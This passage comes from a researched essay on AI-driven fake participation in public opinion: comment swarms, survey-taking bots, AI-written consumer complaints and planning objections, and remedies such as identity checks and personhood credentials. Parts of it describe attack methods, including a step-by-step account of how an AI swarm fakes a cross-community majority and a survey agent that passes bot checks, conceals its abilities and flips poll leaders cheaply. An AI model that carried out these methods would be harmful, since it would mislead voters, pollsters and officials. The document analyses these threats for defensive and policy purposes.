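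The fake comments in these experiments had an advantage they rarely have elsewhere, because they all agreed with one another, whereas a real thread usually includes someone who objects. The comments also contained arguments, so readers may have responded to a reason for doubting Russia's guilt rather than to the number of people who doubted it. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to compare the same arguments coming from one person and from many.

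*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) made a similar comparison with AI agents as the audience. When the agents saw the same amount of material, spreading it over several sources gave no reliable advantage over a single source. Human readers may respond differently because, unlike language models, they can fear their neighbours' disapproval.

On current evidence, fake comments distort people's picture of what others think much more easily than they change convictions. Even if no one's convictions change, a voter who wrongly believes that a candidate has no support may vote for someone else, and a journalist may report a backlash that hardly exists.

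### AI swarms

The operations in South Korea and China depended on human staff or fairly simple programs. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect language models to remove many of their limits. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features:

- The agents keep lasting identities and remember earlier conversations.
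- They pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt as people and platforms respond.
- They need little human supervision.
- They can operate on several platforms.

An older botnet that posts one slogan from 5,000 accounts has the second feature only weakly, if at all. It is easy to find because platforms look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence. A swarm could instead give each account its own slang, posting times and interests.

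The path from many such accounts to a false majority runs as follows.

1. The agents map a social network and join communities that have little to do with one another, such as a parents' group and a hunting forum.
2. They introduce the same claim in each, in words that suit its members.
3. They like and repeat one another's posts, so that the platform shows the claim to more people.
4. Members who come across it in several unconnected places take it for a view that crosses political lines.
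5. Some adopt it, because people often follow their peers more than the evidence, and pass it on. Real people now spread it too.

The fourth step exploits the logic of the ten commenters. Agreement between a parents' group and a hunting forum seems especially informative because their members seem unlikely to have influenced each other.

Schroeder and colleagues document some parts of this account and project others. They cite laboratory experiments in which language models changed firmly held beliefs, deepfakes in 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. They give no example of a complete swarm. They project that one operator could control thousands of personas, run millions of small tests of which wording works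 best, and slowly change a community's culture. They describe the harms to democracy as conditional and think a move to smaller online communities or trusted news outlets could reduce them.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper by a partly different group, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. It describes four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to write messages, and at the second, they direct a set of AI personas. At the third, AI agents adapt the campaign with less supervision, and at the fourth, they revise its goals themselves. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and trusted accounts while AI supplies volume and translation. They cite a report on a pro-government network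 in Rwanda that used AI on X (formerly Twitter).

Only about 36 percent of people in Africa use the internet, which limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. But that minority includes many of the journalists, officials and teachers who shape what everyone else hears. If they mistake a false online majority for national opinion, radio programmes may spread the error to people who have never seen the posts.

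A simulation supports one part of the projection. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), AI agents ran an influence campaign on an artificial social network. Agents told only which others shared their goals coordinated almost as well as agents that discussed and voted on a plan. An operator might therefore not need to send detailed orders, which would leave fewer traces for investigators. The simulation does not show whether such a campaign would persuade people.

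### What Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign achieved

The best evidence against large effects comes from a real operation. During the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company with ties to the state, used Twitter accounts to pose as Americans. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans to surveys the same people answered during the campaign.

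One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to the Russian posts. Most of the people who saw many of these posts were strong Republicans, who were unlikely to vote for Hillary Clinton anyway. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with about 106 from national news media. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between seeing the Russian posts and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting.

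Schroeder and colleagues cite this result themselves and attribute it partly to the cost and slow pace of human staff, which AI could overcome. But the Russian campaign's main difficulty seems to have been reaching people who did not already agree with it. Cheaper writing doesn't solve that, because new accounts have no followers, however well written their posts are. A swarm might do better by joining existing groups and talking to their members, although it would have to win their trust first.

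The finding is also limited to one platform and one campaign, and the sample was too small to rule out an effect of a few votes in a thousand. Eady and colleagues measured what people believed and how they voted, whereas the experiments with fake comments found their clearest effects on what people thought others believed.

In 2018 Josephine Lukito and Chris Wells searched 33 major US news outlets and found that 32 had quoted at least one tweet from the Russian accounts, usually as an example of what ordinary Americans thought. Readers of those articles could get a false impression of public opinion even if they never used Twitter.

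### A program that answers surveys

Many online polls rely on panels of paid volunteers, and invented people can join these "opt-in" surveys too. This matters because citizens might turn to polls to learn what others think if comments and likes are unreliable.

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes online surveys by itself. The program works in five steps.

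1. The program draws an invented person at random, with an age, sex, race, education, income, state and party that follow census estimates where possible.
2. It reads the survey page and identifies each question and its possible answers. It turns the sound of any video into text and describes the pictures in words.
3. It gives a language model the question, the invented person's details, and all the earlier questions and answers.
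4. The model chooses an answer that fits.
5. The program enters the answer after a realistic reading time, moving the mouse as a person would and typing one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections.

Westwood used OpenAI's o4-mini, which is far weaker than current models, with a single prompt of about 500 words. A memory of earlier answers kept each invented person consistent. One, an 88-year-old grandmother, said she had three children but spent no time at children's sports events, because hers had grown up. Those without a high school diploma made more spelling mistakes than graduates.

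Surveys include questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. The program passed these in 99.8 percent of 6,000 attempts. One question asked humans to type the number 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program always typed 17. It also hid its abilities, declining 97.7 percent of the time when asked to do something few people can, such as write code in the old programming language FORTRAN.

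A single extra sentence could then bias its answers. Without it, 38.3 percent of the invented people preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. That share rose to 97.3 percent with an instruction to favour Republicans and fell to 1 percent with an instruction to favour Democrats. The invented people still reported the same mix of party loyalties, so a pollster who checked only whether the sample had the right number of Democrats would have missed the bias.

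A small number of fake answers can change who leads in a poll of a close race. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 fakes for the other candidate reverse it. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents on average, and calculated that between 10 and 52 fakes would have changed the leader in each. Averaging several polls gives only partial protection. In a simulated series of ten polls, adding fewer than 30 fakes to each of five turned a narrow lead into an apparent tie.

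### Getting into the sample

Those figures depend on the fakes already being in the poll. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing a set of questions is much easier than staying undetected in a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's identity, devices and behaviour over many surveys. They also complain that Westwood withheld the program's code, so nobody else can test it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

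Suppose a pollster's panel has 100,000 members, and one in five answers any given invitation. To get 1,600 answers, the pollster invites 8,000 members at random. A fake account that always answers has an 8 percent chance of being invited, so an attacker who wants 52 fakes in the poll needs about 650 accounts, and one who wants 10 needs 125. Each account has to look like a real member for weeks or months beforehand. Running 650 such accounts is much harder than writing 52 sets of answers, but a determined political organisation could probably do it. Surveys that recruit whoever clicks on an advertisement or a public link have no such barrier. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) cites a study in which bots produced over 95 percent of the responses recruited through Twitter.

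Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how many machines are taking surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes the first, which Prolific funded. The study's detector flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 percent of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people, so the flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Westwood pointed out that outsiders could not check the detector. The study also used only participants with good records, so it may have missed newer fake participants.

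In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) openly describe the tests they used, which they first tried on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed but ordinary AI agents often failed. One checked for inhuman typing, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read.

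| Where the answers came from | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Not everyone who failed was a machine, since a person who pastes in an answer from elsewhere can fail the typing test. The samples are also small, so the ranking in the middle of the table is uncertain. But in both studies, MTurk is by far the worst source and Prolific has few obvious machines.

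Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to build agents that could beat the tests. Six agents whose designers had not seen the survey failed every time. The tests never caught a seventh agent, whose designer knew all five of them, although the designer did not try to get past one, a CAPTCHA. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are too slow and expensive to make money.

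This is reassuring about people who cheat for the reward, but someone who wants to change a headline doesn't need to make a profit. At $6.23 each, 52 surveys cost $324. The attacker's main expenses would be the accounts and the work of finding out which tests the pollster uses. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep changing their tests.

People who let a chatbot answer for them are a separate problem. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which about a third of participants said they had used AI on questions that asked for a written answer. These are real people who are each counted once, but the answers they submit may not reflect what they think.

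### Polls that nobody can volunteer for

Pollsters can keep invented people out by choosing whom to ask. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who oversees its methods, explains that the center picks addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by post. Nobody can sign up uninvited, and each member has one account, so nobody can add hundreds of accounts. Members still answer mostly online, and some may ask a chatbot for help.

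Cheating would also earn less on Pew's panel than on opt-in sites. Kennedy imagines a cheat whose five AI accounts earn $1 a survey on opt-in sites and bring in $30,000 a month, which would require each account to take 200 surveys a day. A member of Pew's panel takes fewer than two surveys a month at an average of $11 each, so a cheat would earn at most $22 a month. A political attacker would not care about the money but would still need an invitation. Westwood agrees that samples drawn from addresses or random telephone numbers are likely to be immune. NORC, which runs another panel of this kind, has met half of its members in person and spoken to another quarter by phone.

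Opt-in polls had trouble with false answers before language models could take surveys. Some people rush through for the reward and tend to answer "yes" to everything. In December 2023 an Economist/YouGov poll suggested that 20 percent of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own panel, the figure was 3 percent. By then news outlets had spread the higher number widely, and many readers must have concluded that the belief was common. According to Kennedy, opt-in polls are often accurate on simpler questions, such as whether adults approve of the president.

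Random selection does not make a poll accurate. Kennedy says that some recent election polls with random samples were far off because the pollsters had weighted them badly. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, go further and argue that random sampling is no longer a reliable sign of a good survey. They work for Verasight, which sells both random and non-random samples. The main weakness of random sampling is that most people ignore the invitation. Only about 3 percent of the people Pew first approaches end up answering a typical survey, and they may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting cannot correct.

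Instead of surveying people, some companies describe a population to a language model and report the answers it predicts, a practice called silicon sampling. Kennedy says such estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much people disagree. A company that publishes them as a poll has invented its respondents, just as a bot operator invents supporters, even if it discloses this in the small print.

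## Whether genuine speakers lose or gain

Fake messages can harm honest speakers even when they fool nobody. Officials who know that fakes are common may stop trusting letters from strangers, and honest people may stop writing. But the tools used to invent supporters also help people who lack the time, fluency or legal knowledge to write a good letter. Genuine speakers might therefore lose in some channels and gain in others.

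### How honest letters could lose their weight

The pessimistic prediction runs as follows.

1. Officials learn that some letters are fake but cannot tell which, so they give less weight to all of them.
2. They rely more on lobbyists and other people they already know.
3. Messages written with AI, honest or not, take up so much staff time that each one gets less attention.
4. Citizens decide that writing is pointless. As they drop out, fakes make up a larger share of what arrives, and officials have more reason to distrust the rest.

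If an agency gets 9,000 genuine comments and 1,000 fake ones, 10 percent are fake. If half of the genuine commenters then give up commenting, the fake share rises to 18 percent without any new fakes.

The clearest signs of the first step come from outside the United States. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes surges of comments on German environmental impact assessments and on Japan's energy plan, which officials or outside observers attributed to AI. In both cases the authorities dismissed responses in batches, and in Japan they also blocked some internet addresses. Anyone who had written a genuine response in one of those batches lost the chance to have it considered.

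When some opponents of a proposal are fake, its supporters can use that fact to dismiss all of them. Suppose a council receives 10,000 letters objecting to a bypass, each under a different name, and the builder proves that 500 are forged. That still leaves 9,500 objectors, but the builder can call the whole campaign fraudulent, which gives a councillor who already favoured the road an excuse to ignore everyone. The genuine objectors struggle to rebut this because each can vouch for only one letter. Something similar happened in Washington State, where well-founded complaints about false sign-ins left real opponents of the tax on millionaires insisting that they were not bots.

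People may gain by dismissing true evidence as fake, an advantage the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians gained support by calling a true story about their scandal misinformation when participants had read the story, but not when they had seen it on video. Most messages to officials are also text, so the tactic may work against them, although dismissing thousands of constituents may be harder than dismissing one news report.

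There is less evidence for the second step. Susan Lerner, the director of the advocacy group Common Cause New York, told Gothamist that politicians might trust email less and focus more on meeting people face to face. That would favour people who live nearby and are free on weekdays, as well as lobbyists who already get appointments. Employers responded similarly to AI-written cover letters, giving more weight to work histories. A trade association has a comparable record in politics, which someone writing for the first time lacks. Testing the prediction would require records of whom officials listened to before and after they began to distrust their mail.

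### Offices with too much to read

Honest messages can overwhelm an office as easily as fake ones. Schmitz and colleagues screened 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries and found 84 cases in which an official or a credible outside source had attributed a surge in requests to government to AI. In 87 percent of these cases, people used language models to write sophisticated text with little effort and handled the rest of the process themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages.

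Most of the 84 cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith. Only a few involved organised campaigns, such as mass requests for official documents or mass challenges to voters' registrations. An office can therefore run out of time even if every message comes from a real person who agreed to it, believes it and sent it once.

Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the surges. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out, and the list includes only surges that somebody had blamed on AI. They also consider the strain so far modest compared with the strain from earlier mass comment campaigns.

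Those campaigns already made a lot of work for agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* gives the example of the US limit on fine particles in the air, where changing one number took three years and involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. The comments can't account for all of that time, since the agency also had to settle scientific disputes and prepare for lawsuits.

### Whether people stop writing

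The most direct test of the fourth step would be to tell some people about AI-written mail and see whether they still want to write. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, planned such an experiment as a follow-up to Kreps and Kriner's work on state legislators. They would tell a random selection of American adults how people can use language models to write to politicians, then ask participants how effective emailing a representative is and whether they intend to do it. They do not appear to have published any results.

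Two smaller experiments come close to testing whether genuine speakers lose or gain. In one, *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E-Rulemaking*, Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues (2025) showed 149 Americans a proposed federal rule on who counts as a gun dealer. Some participants then read comments that were all different, while others read a set that included repeated comments from both sides. The researchers expected the duplicates to discourage the people who cared most about gun ownership, but the duplicates had no significant effect on anyone's intention to use regulations.gov. Intention depended instead on how engaged people already were, averaging 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5 among the least engaged and 3.71 among the most engaged.

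In the second experiment, 250 other participants also learned whether the agency filtered comments with staff, AI or both. The method did not significantly affect their intention to comment, their trust in the agency, or how legitimate they thought the resulting rule would be. This is mildly good news for the IRS. Zank reports in *The IRS may turn to AI to tackle deluge of public comments* that the IRS is considering an AI tool to analyse comments, and that its lawyers are checking whether such a tool would meet the legal requirements for reviewing them.

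Both experiments were too small to rule out modest effects. The second had 51 highly engaged participants across six conditions, so only eight or nine in each. Participants also saw ordinary copies, which are easy to recognise. Someone who isn't discouraged by a form letter might still stop writing after learning that officials can't tell a constituent's email from a machine's.

People also seem willing to accept AI in the replies they get from legislators. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* reports that in a 2023 experiment by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, generic replies earned little trust, while AI-assisted replies earned significantly more, especially when a person had helped write them. Constituents may care more about getting a relevant answer than about how the office produced it.

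### Complaints to the US consumer finance bureau

People who deal with government have to learn the rules, fill in forms and put up with the stress of explaining themselves again and again. Schmitz and colleagues expect AI to reduce all three burdens, and cite an estimate that about 1 percent of requests to Google's Gemini already concern dealings with government.

The best evidence on who uses this help comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). According to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026), the bureau usually passes a complaint to the company, which often answers within 15 days. The complaint then enters a public database without the person's details, so researchers can see what people wrote and whether it worked.

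Shin, Kim and Shin (2023), in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, ran more than 1.1 million complaints from March 2015 to March 2024 through a commercial AI detector. They counted a complaint as probably AI-written only if the detector's confidence was at least 99 percent. The share of such complaints was close to zero before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and reached 9.8 percent in March 2024. Another method, which estimates the AI-written share of a large body of text from its word frequencies, gives about 18 percent by late 2024.

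People in places with more obstacles to writing took up the tools early. Use at first rose fastest in areas where many residents had limited English, although by 2024 it was similar everywhere. The AI-written share, estimated from word frequencies, was about 20 percent in areas with relatively few graduates and about 17 percent in areas with more, whereas new technology usually spreads first where people are more educated. But these figures describe neighbourhoods, and the person using ChatGPT in an area with few graduates may be one of the graduates. Shin and colleagues also found less use of AI where more households lacked internet access.

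Companies offered some relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, in response to 49.3 percent of the complaints that were probably AI-written, compared with 39.9 percent of those that a person had probably written alone. The difference remained after Shin and colleagues allowed for the type of problem and the date.

People who use AI may differ from others in ways that also help them win. Shin and colleagues tried to account for this by using local internet access and English proficiency, which they argue affect AI use but don't directly affect companies' decisions. This analysis also suggested that AI helps. But their argument is open to doubt, because areas with weaker English may also have different kinds of disputes or more firms that file complaints for a fee.

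Their experiments give more convincing evidence of the effect of the writing itself. They took 20 complaints written before ChatGPT was released and had GPT-4 make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. In the first experiment, 210 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer compensation. The average was 3.52 for the edited complaints and 2.78 for the originals. A later experiment with 400 people who had worked in finance gave similar results.

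If the same facts earn more sympathy when presented well, people who write badly were at a disadvantage before AI, and AI reduces that disadvantage. But better writing can also help a false complaint.

The advantage may have shrunk since then. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, says companies now refuse relief more often because they think the bureau "has lost its bite". The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that companies reported relief in about 37 percent of complaints in 2025. That is lower than either of Shin and colleagues' figures, but it includes complaints without published text.

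### The reported fivefold rise

Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026, and that ordinary people using AI, rather than bad actors, were responsible. The official totals support the claim about the increase better than the claim about who caused it.

| Year | Complaints received | Multiple of 2019 total |
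|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 4.7 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 9.0 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 18.8 |

Complaints in 2025 were four times the 2023 total and almost seven times the 2021 total. This is consistent with a roughly fivefold rise from 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, to the end of 2025. But complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, so AI cannot explain the whole increase.

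The bureau blames different people from the ones Chen credits. It says language models and AI agents "empower bad actors to flood the system" with repeated and baseless complaints. It also blames credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad marks removed from their credit records, and influencers who give financial advice online. Some of this activity needs no AI. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* describes TikTok influencers who told followers to complain to the bureau to get money from a nonexistent legal settlement. The bureau received roughly 15,000 complaints about the payment service Zelle in two months.

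Many of the complaints also appear to be copied. A fraud commentator used Claude to compare 3.8 million published complaints, and Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* reports that 1.7 million were exact duplicates. People can copy a template without using AI, but if a language model wrote the template, a detector would flag every copy. The number of AI-written complaints may therefore be much larger than the number of people who asked a chatbot for help.

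The number of complaints also doesn't equal the number of people complaining. Credit reports account for 88 percent of the 2025 total, and one person can use a single form to complain about as many as four companies.

Companies returned about 470,000 of the nearly 6 million complaints they received in 2025, or 8 percent, because they suspected the consumer of fraud. One national credit agency, which has an obvious interest in dismissing complaints about itself, made more than nine-tenths of those returns. In about 5.4 million cases, companies confirmed that they dealt with the person named and answered the complaint. Credit agencies hold records on most American adults, so these confirmations show that most of the names were real, but not who wrote the complaints. The official figures therefore don't show how much of the rise came from ordinary people.

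### When misuse makes complaining harder for everyone

The bureau says the flood of complaints has made genuine grievances harder to address, but its own figures show little sign of delay. Of the complaints it forwarded to companies, it sent 97 percent within a day, and the companies answered 99.6 percent on time, though their answers may have become less careful.

The damage is easier to see in the count of complaints, which the bureau uses to spot trends and decide which companies to investigate. According to Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026), an article by a law firm, the bureau now warns that the data no longer reliably reflect the market. A genuine victim of a bank's mistake may still get a refund, but the complaint is weaker evidence to officials that the bank has a problem.

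Genuine complainants also face new obstacles. In February 2026 the bureau added pages of warnings to its website, telling people in bold, legalistic language to take credit report disputes to the credit agency first. Experts quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* fear that this will discourage older people and low-income families with legitimate complaints. Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America argued that obstructing complaints also deprives state officials of an early warning system.

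This is close to the pessimistic prediction, since misuse by some people led to a rule that burdens everyone. But the bureau's motives may be mixed, because it worked out later changes with Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three credit agencies that people complain about most. As with the builder of the bypass, real abuse gave the companies a good argument for something they had other reasons to want.

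### Planning objections written by AI

Help with writing can cause problems even when nobody misuses it. In November 2025 The Guardian reported on Objector, a British service that charged £45 to scan a planning application for grounds of objection, rank them by likely impact, and draft a letter and a speech to the planning committee. Its founders, a couple who had spent hundreds of hours opposing a plan near their home in Kent, said they wanted to give everyone a voice. A planning lawyer told the newspaper that some AI-written objections cited earlier decisions that did not exist.

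Suppose a developer applies to build 20 homes, and 30 neighbours dislike the plan. Without help, 15 of them write a short letter, and a planning officer needs ten minutes to read each one. With the tool, all 30 send detailed letters that cite policies and past decisions, and each takes an hour to check. The officer's work rises from two and a half hours to 30. The neighbours have done nothing wrong, and one of them may have found a real flood risk that the council had missed. But the extra work means that other applicants, such as a family hoping to extend their kitchen, wait longer for permission.

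The neighbours' advantage may also fade. The first resident who cites the right policy stands out, but once everyone does it, the officer may start to skim. A neighbour who still writes without a tool might then look less serious, even if they make the best point. The extra objections may still be enough to send the application to a committee, though.

The evidence that this is happening is limited. Schmitz and colleagues list consultations on British local plans, which set out where councils will allow building, as one case where responses have become more numerous and more complex. Officials have started using AI to analyse the comments. Neither development shows how often people use AI to object to individual planning applications, or whether those objections succeed more often.

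### One message or ten thousand

Whether individuals or organisations gain more depends largely on what officials do with the messages.

| What officials do | A person with one message | An organisation with many |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each message by its content | Gains from clearer writing | Gains little from repetition |
| Count messages | Adds one voice | Adds as many as it can recruit or invent |
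| Distrust messages from strangers | Loses the main way to be heard | Loses the value of its letters but can still send a lobbyist |

Complaints fit the first row best, which may be why most evidence of gains comes from them. A bank that corrects one customer's account can also correct another's. Political messages compete more directly, because an agency cannot both adopt a rule and withdraw it. A tool that helps both sides equally may therefore leave the outcome unchanged, although officials may understand each side better.

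When officials count the letters they receive, the time AI saves favours organisations. If AI cuts the time it takes to write a letter from an hour to five minutes, one person saves 55 minutes, while a group that wants a different letter for each of 10,000 supporters saves more than 9,000 hours. Even if every supporter is real and sends only one letter, the group gets much more from the tool than someone who has no group to join.

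AI may not bring in people who have never tried to contact officials. Early survey research described by Purdue University suggests that politics remains inaccessible to many of them even when the tools are easy to use. People who already trusted government or had been in touch with it were less likely to support using AI to contact officials, perhaps because they wanted to keep the influence they had.

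Intermediaries can also use channels meant for individuals at scale. Schmitz and colleagues point to claims companies, which took a share of the payout for submitting templated claims in bulk for delayed flights and injuries long before language models. A credit repair firm with 10,000 clients can send 10,000 complaints, each in a different person's name. If the clients have real errors on their records and approve what the firm sends, the firm helps people who might never have complained. If it disputes accurate debts or files without asking, the clients' names hide that the complaints come from a single business.

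## Ways to protect the count, and what each costs

An office that receives 10,000 complaints through one credit repair firm would want to know whether each client exists, agreed to the complaint, believes it and appears only once. No remedy can check what people believe, and most remedies burden some honest speakers.

| Remedy | Tests it helps with | Main gap | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
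| Email or phone confirmation | Exists, agreed | Disposable addresses, extra phone numbers | People without a phone or email address |
| Identity-checked portal | Exists, counts once | People who lend their accounts | People without current documents |
| Proof of personhood | Exists, counts once | Rented credentials | People the issuer turns away |
| Impersonation and fraud law | Agreed | Hard to prove who knew | Campaigns that must keep records |
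| Labels on AI text | None | Liars don't label | Honest people who use AI |
| Grouping similar comments | Counts once, sometimes | Reworded copies | Supporters whose added details go unread |
| Detecting AI text | None directly | Human-written fakes | Honest people who use AI or whom the detector misjudges |
| Random samples | Exists, counts once | Few people accept the invitation | Small groups with a lot at stake |

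### Email links and secure portals

Email confirmation is the lightest check. The site sends a link to the address on the comment and counts the comment only after someone clicks the link. If the email includes the comment's full text, the named person can also approve the wording. In 2017 this would have alerted many of the people whose names the broadband industry's firms had used. It would have been much less effective against the student who opposed repeal, because the student's comments used disposable addresses and a program can open an email and click a link.

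Requiring a code sent by text message makes cheating more expensive. Getting past that check costs an average of $0.26 in the US, so phone numbers for a million comments would cost about $260,000. That would stop most students, but a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake might pay it. The check also excludes people without a phone, and someone with two numbers can still comment twice.

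A secure portal goes further by requiring people to log in to an account that the operator has tied to an identity document. This makes it much harder to comment under an invented identity, and staff can find repeats by sorting the accounts. But it also makes commenting harder for people without the right papers. The University of Maryland's *Who Lacks ID in America Today?* (2024) estimated that about 21 million adult US citizens had no current driver's licence. Many of them have a passport or another card, but finding and scanning it may take longer than writing the comment. Non-citizens can also comment on federal rules, so a portal would need some way to admit a foreign student or a Canadian exporter.

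People who seldom write to officials would probably be the first to give up on using a portal. It could therefore make the count of writers more accurate but the writers less representative of the public.

### The case for anonymous speech

Some people have identity documents but good reasons not to show them. A worker at a chemical plant may know that the company's emission reports are wrong but be afraid to say so under their own name because the manager reads the docket.

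US law gives anonymous political speech considerable protection. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. State law required such leaflets to carry the name and address of the person responsible, and the elections commission fined her $100 because some of hers didn't. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the law violated the First Amendment. The majority called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

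McIntyre wrote the leaflets alone, but those that left out her name were signed "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". In the leading case on anonymous leaflets, the court therefore protected a speaker who had made one person look like several.

The decision doesn't settle whether an agency may ask commenters who they are. Ohio had punished someone for an anonymous leaflet, whereas an identity check on a docket would leave people free to speak anonymously elsewhere. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Court held that Washington State could generally release the names of people who had signed a referendum petition, partly because publication helps expose fraud. But a petition signature has a legal effect that a comment lacks, because it helps put a law on the ballot.

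An agency could compromise by checking names without publishing them. That would protect the worker from the manager, though not from the government. It would also remove a safeguard, because people need to be able to search for their name to discover that someone else has used it. The Washington senator listed as an opponent of her own bill was able to complain because the list was public.

### Proving that someone is a person without saying who

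Proof of personhood is meant to avoid this choice. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) describes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. The system relies on AI being unable to appear somewhere in person or break modern cryptography. It might be applied to a docket.

1. A person visits an issuer, such as a passport office, which checks that they are real and have no credential from it already.
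2. The person's phone creates a secret number, *s*, and the issuer signs a credential tied to it without learning the number.
3. To comment on docket *d*, the phone computes a pseudonym *H*(*s*, *d*), where *H* is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards.
4. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that a valid credential lies behind the pseudonym without revealing which one.
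5. The site checks the proof and looks for the pseudonym among the comments it already has. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on the same docket, so a second comment stands out.
6. On another docket the same secret gives an unrelated pseudonym. Even if the site and the issuer compare records, they cannot link the two or find the person's name.

The plant worker could then comment anonymously and still count once. Of the four tests, the credential covers existence and repetition but does almost nothing to establish consent or belief. A consultant could pay 10,000 people $5 each to lend their credentials and, for $50,000, get 10,000 comments that pass every check. People could also give their credentials to AI agents while having only a vague idea of what the agents will send.

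Paid use has already occurred in a simpler system, the cryptocurrency network Idena. It asked all users to solve puzzles at the same time, to stop anyone from keeping more than one account. Puja Ohlhaver and colleagues report in *Compressed to 0* that a few "puppeteers" still gained control of many accounts by paying other people to solve the puzzles.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge a tradeoff in choosing the number of issuers. A single issuer can enforce one credential per person, but it can also silence anyone it rejects. If a docket accepts credentials from five issuers, a person rejected by one can try another, but someone who qualifies with all five can comment five times. An official could still calculate the maximum error, which isn't possible with a web form that accepts any name.

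Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised a different objection in *Does Digital ID Have Risks Even If It's ZK-Wrapped?* (2025). Many people now keep one account under their own name and another for opinions they don't want their family or employer to see. A limit of one account per person would end that, so people could lose privacy even if the cryptography worked. A government or an employer could also force someone to reveal the secret number and then recompute all of that person's pseudonyms. Buterin prefers several overlapping forms of identity, which brings back the problem of the five issuers.

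The objection is stronger for social media than for dockets. Few people need two accounts to comment on the same rule, and a new pseudonym for each docket already keeps their comments on different rules separate. Coercion is a danger in both settings.

Enrolling people has also caused legal problems. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, identifies people by scanning their irises and has offered them cryptocurrency to take part. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the scans it had collected there, partly because the payment cast doubt on people's consent.

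### Punishing false names

The people most clearly wronged in 2017 were those whose names the firms used without permission, and impersonation laws address their complaint directly. California makes it a crime to impersonate "another actual person" online, credibly and without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The penalty is up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine. The law doesn't cover invented people, and prosecutors must prove that the impersonator acted knowingly and with one of those purposes. New York's investigation showed how a chain of contractors can make knowledge almost impossible to prove.

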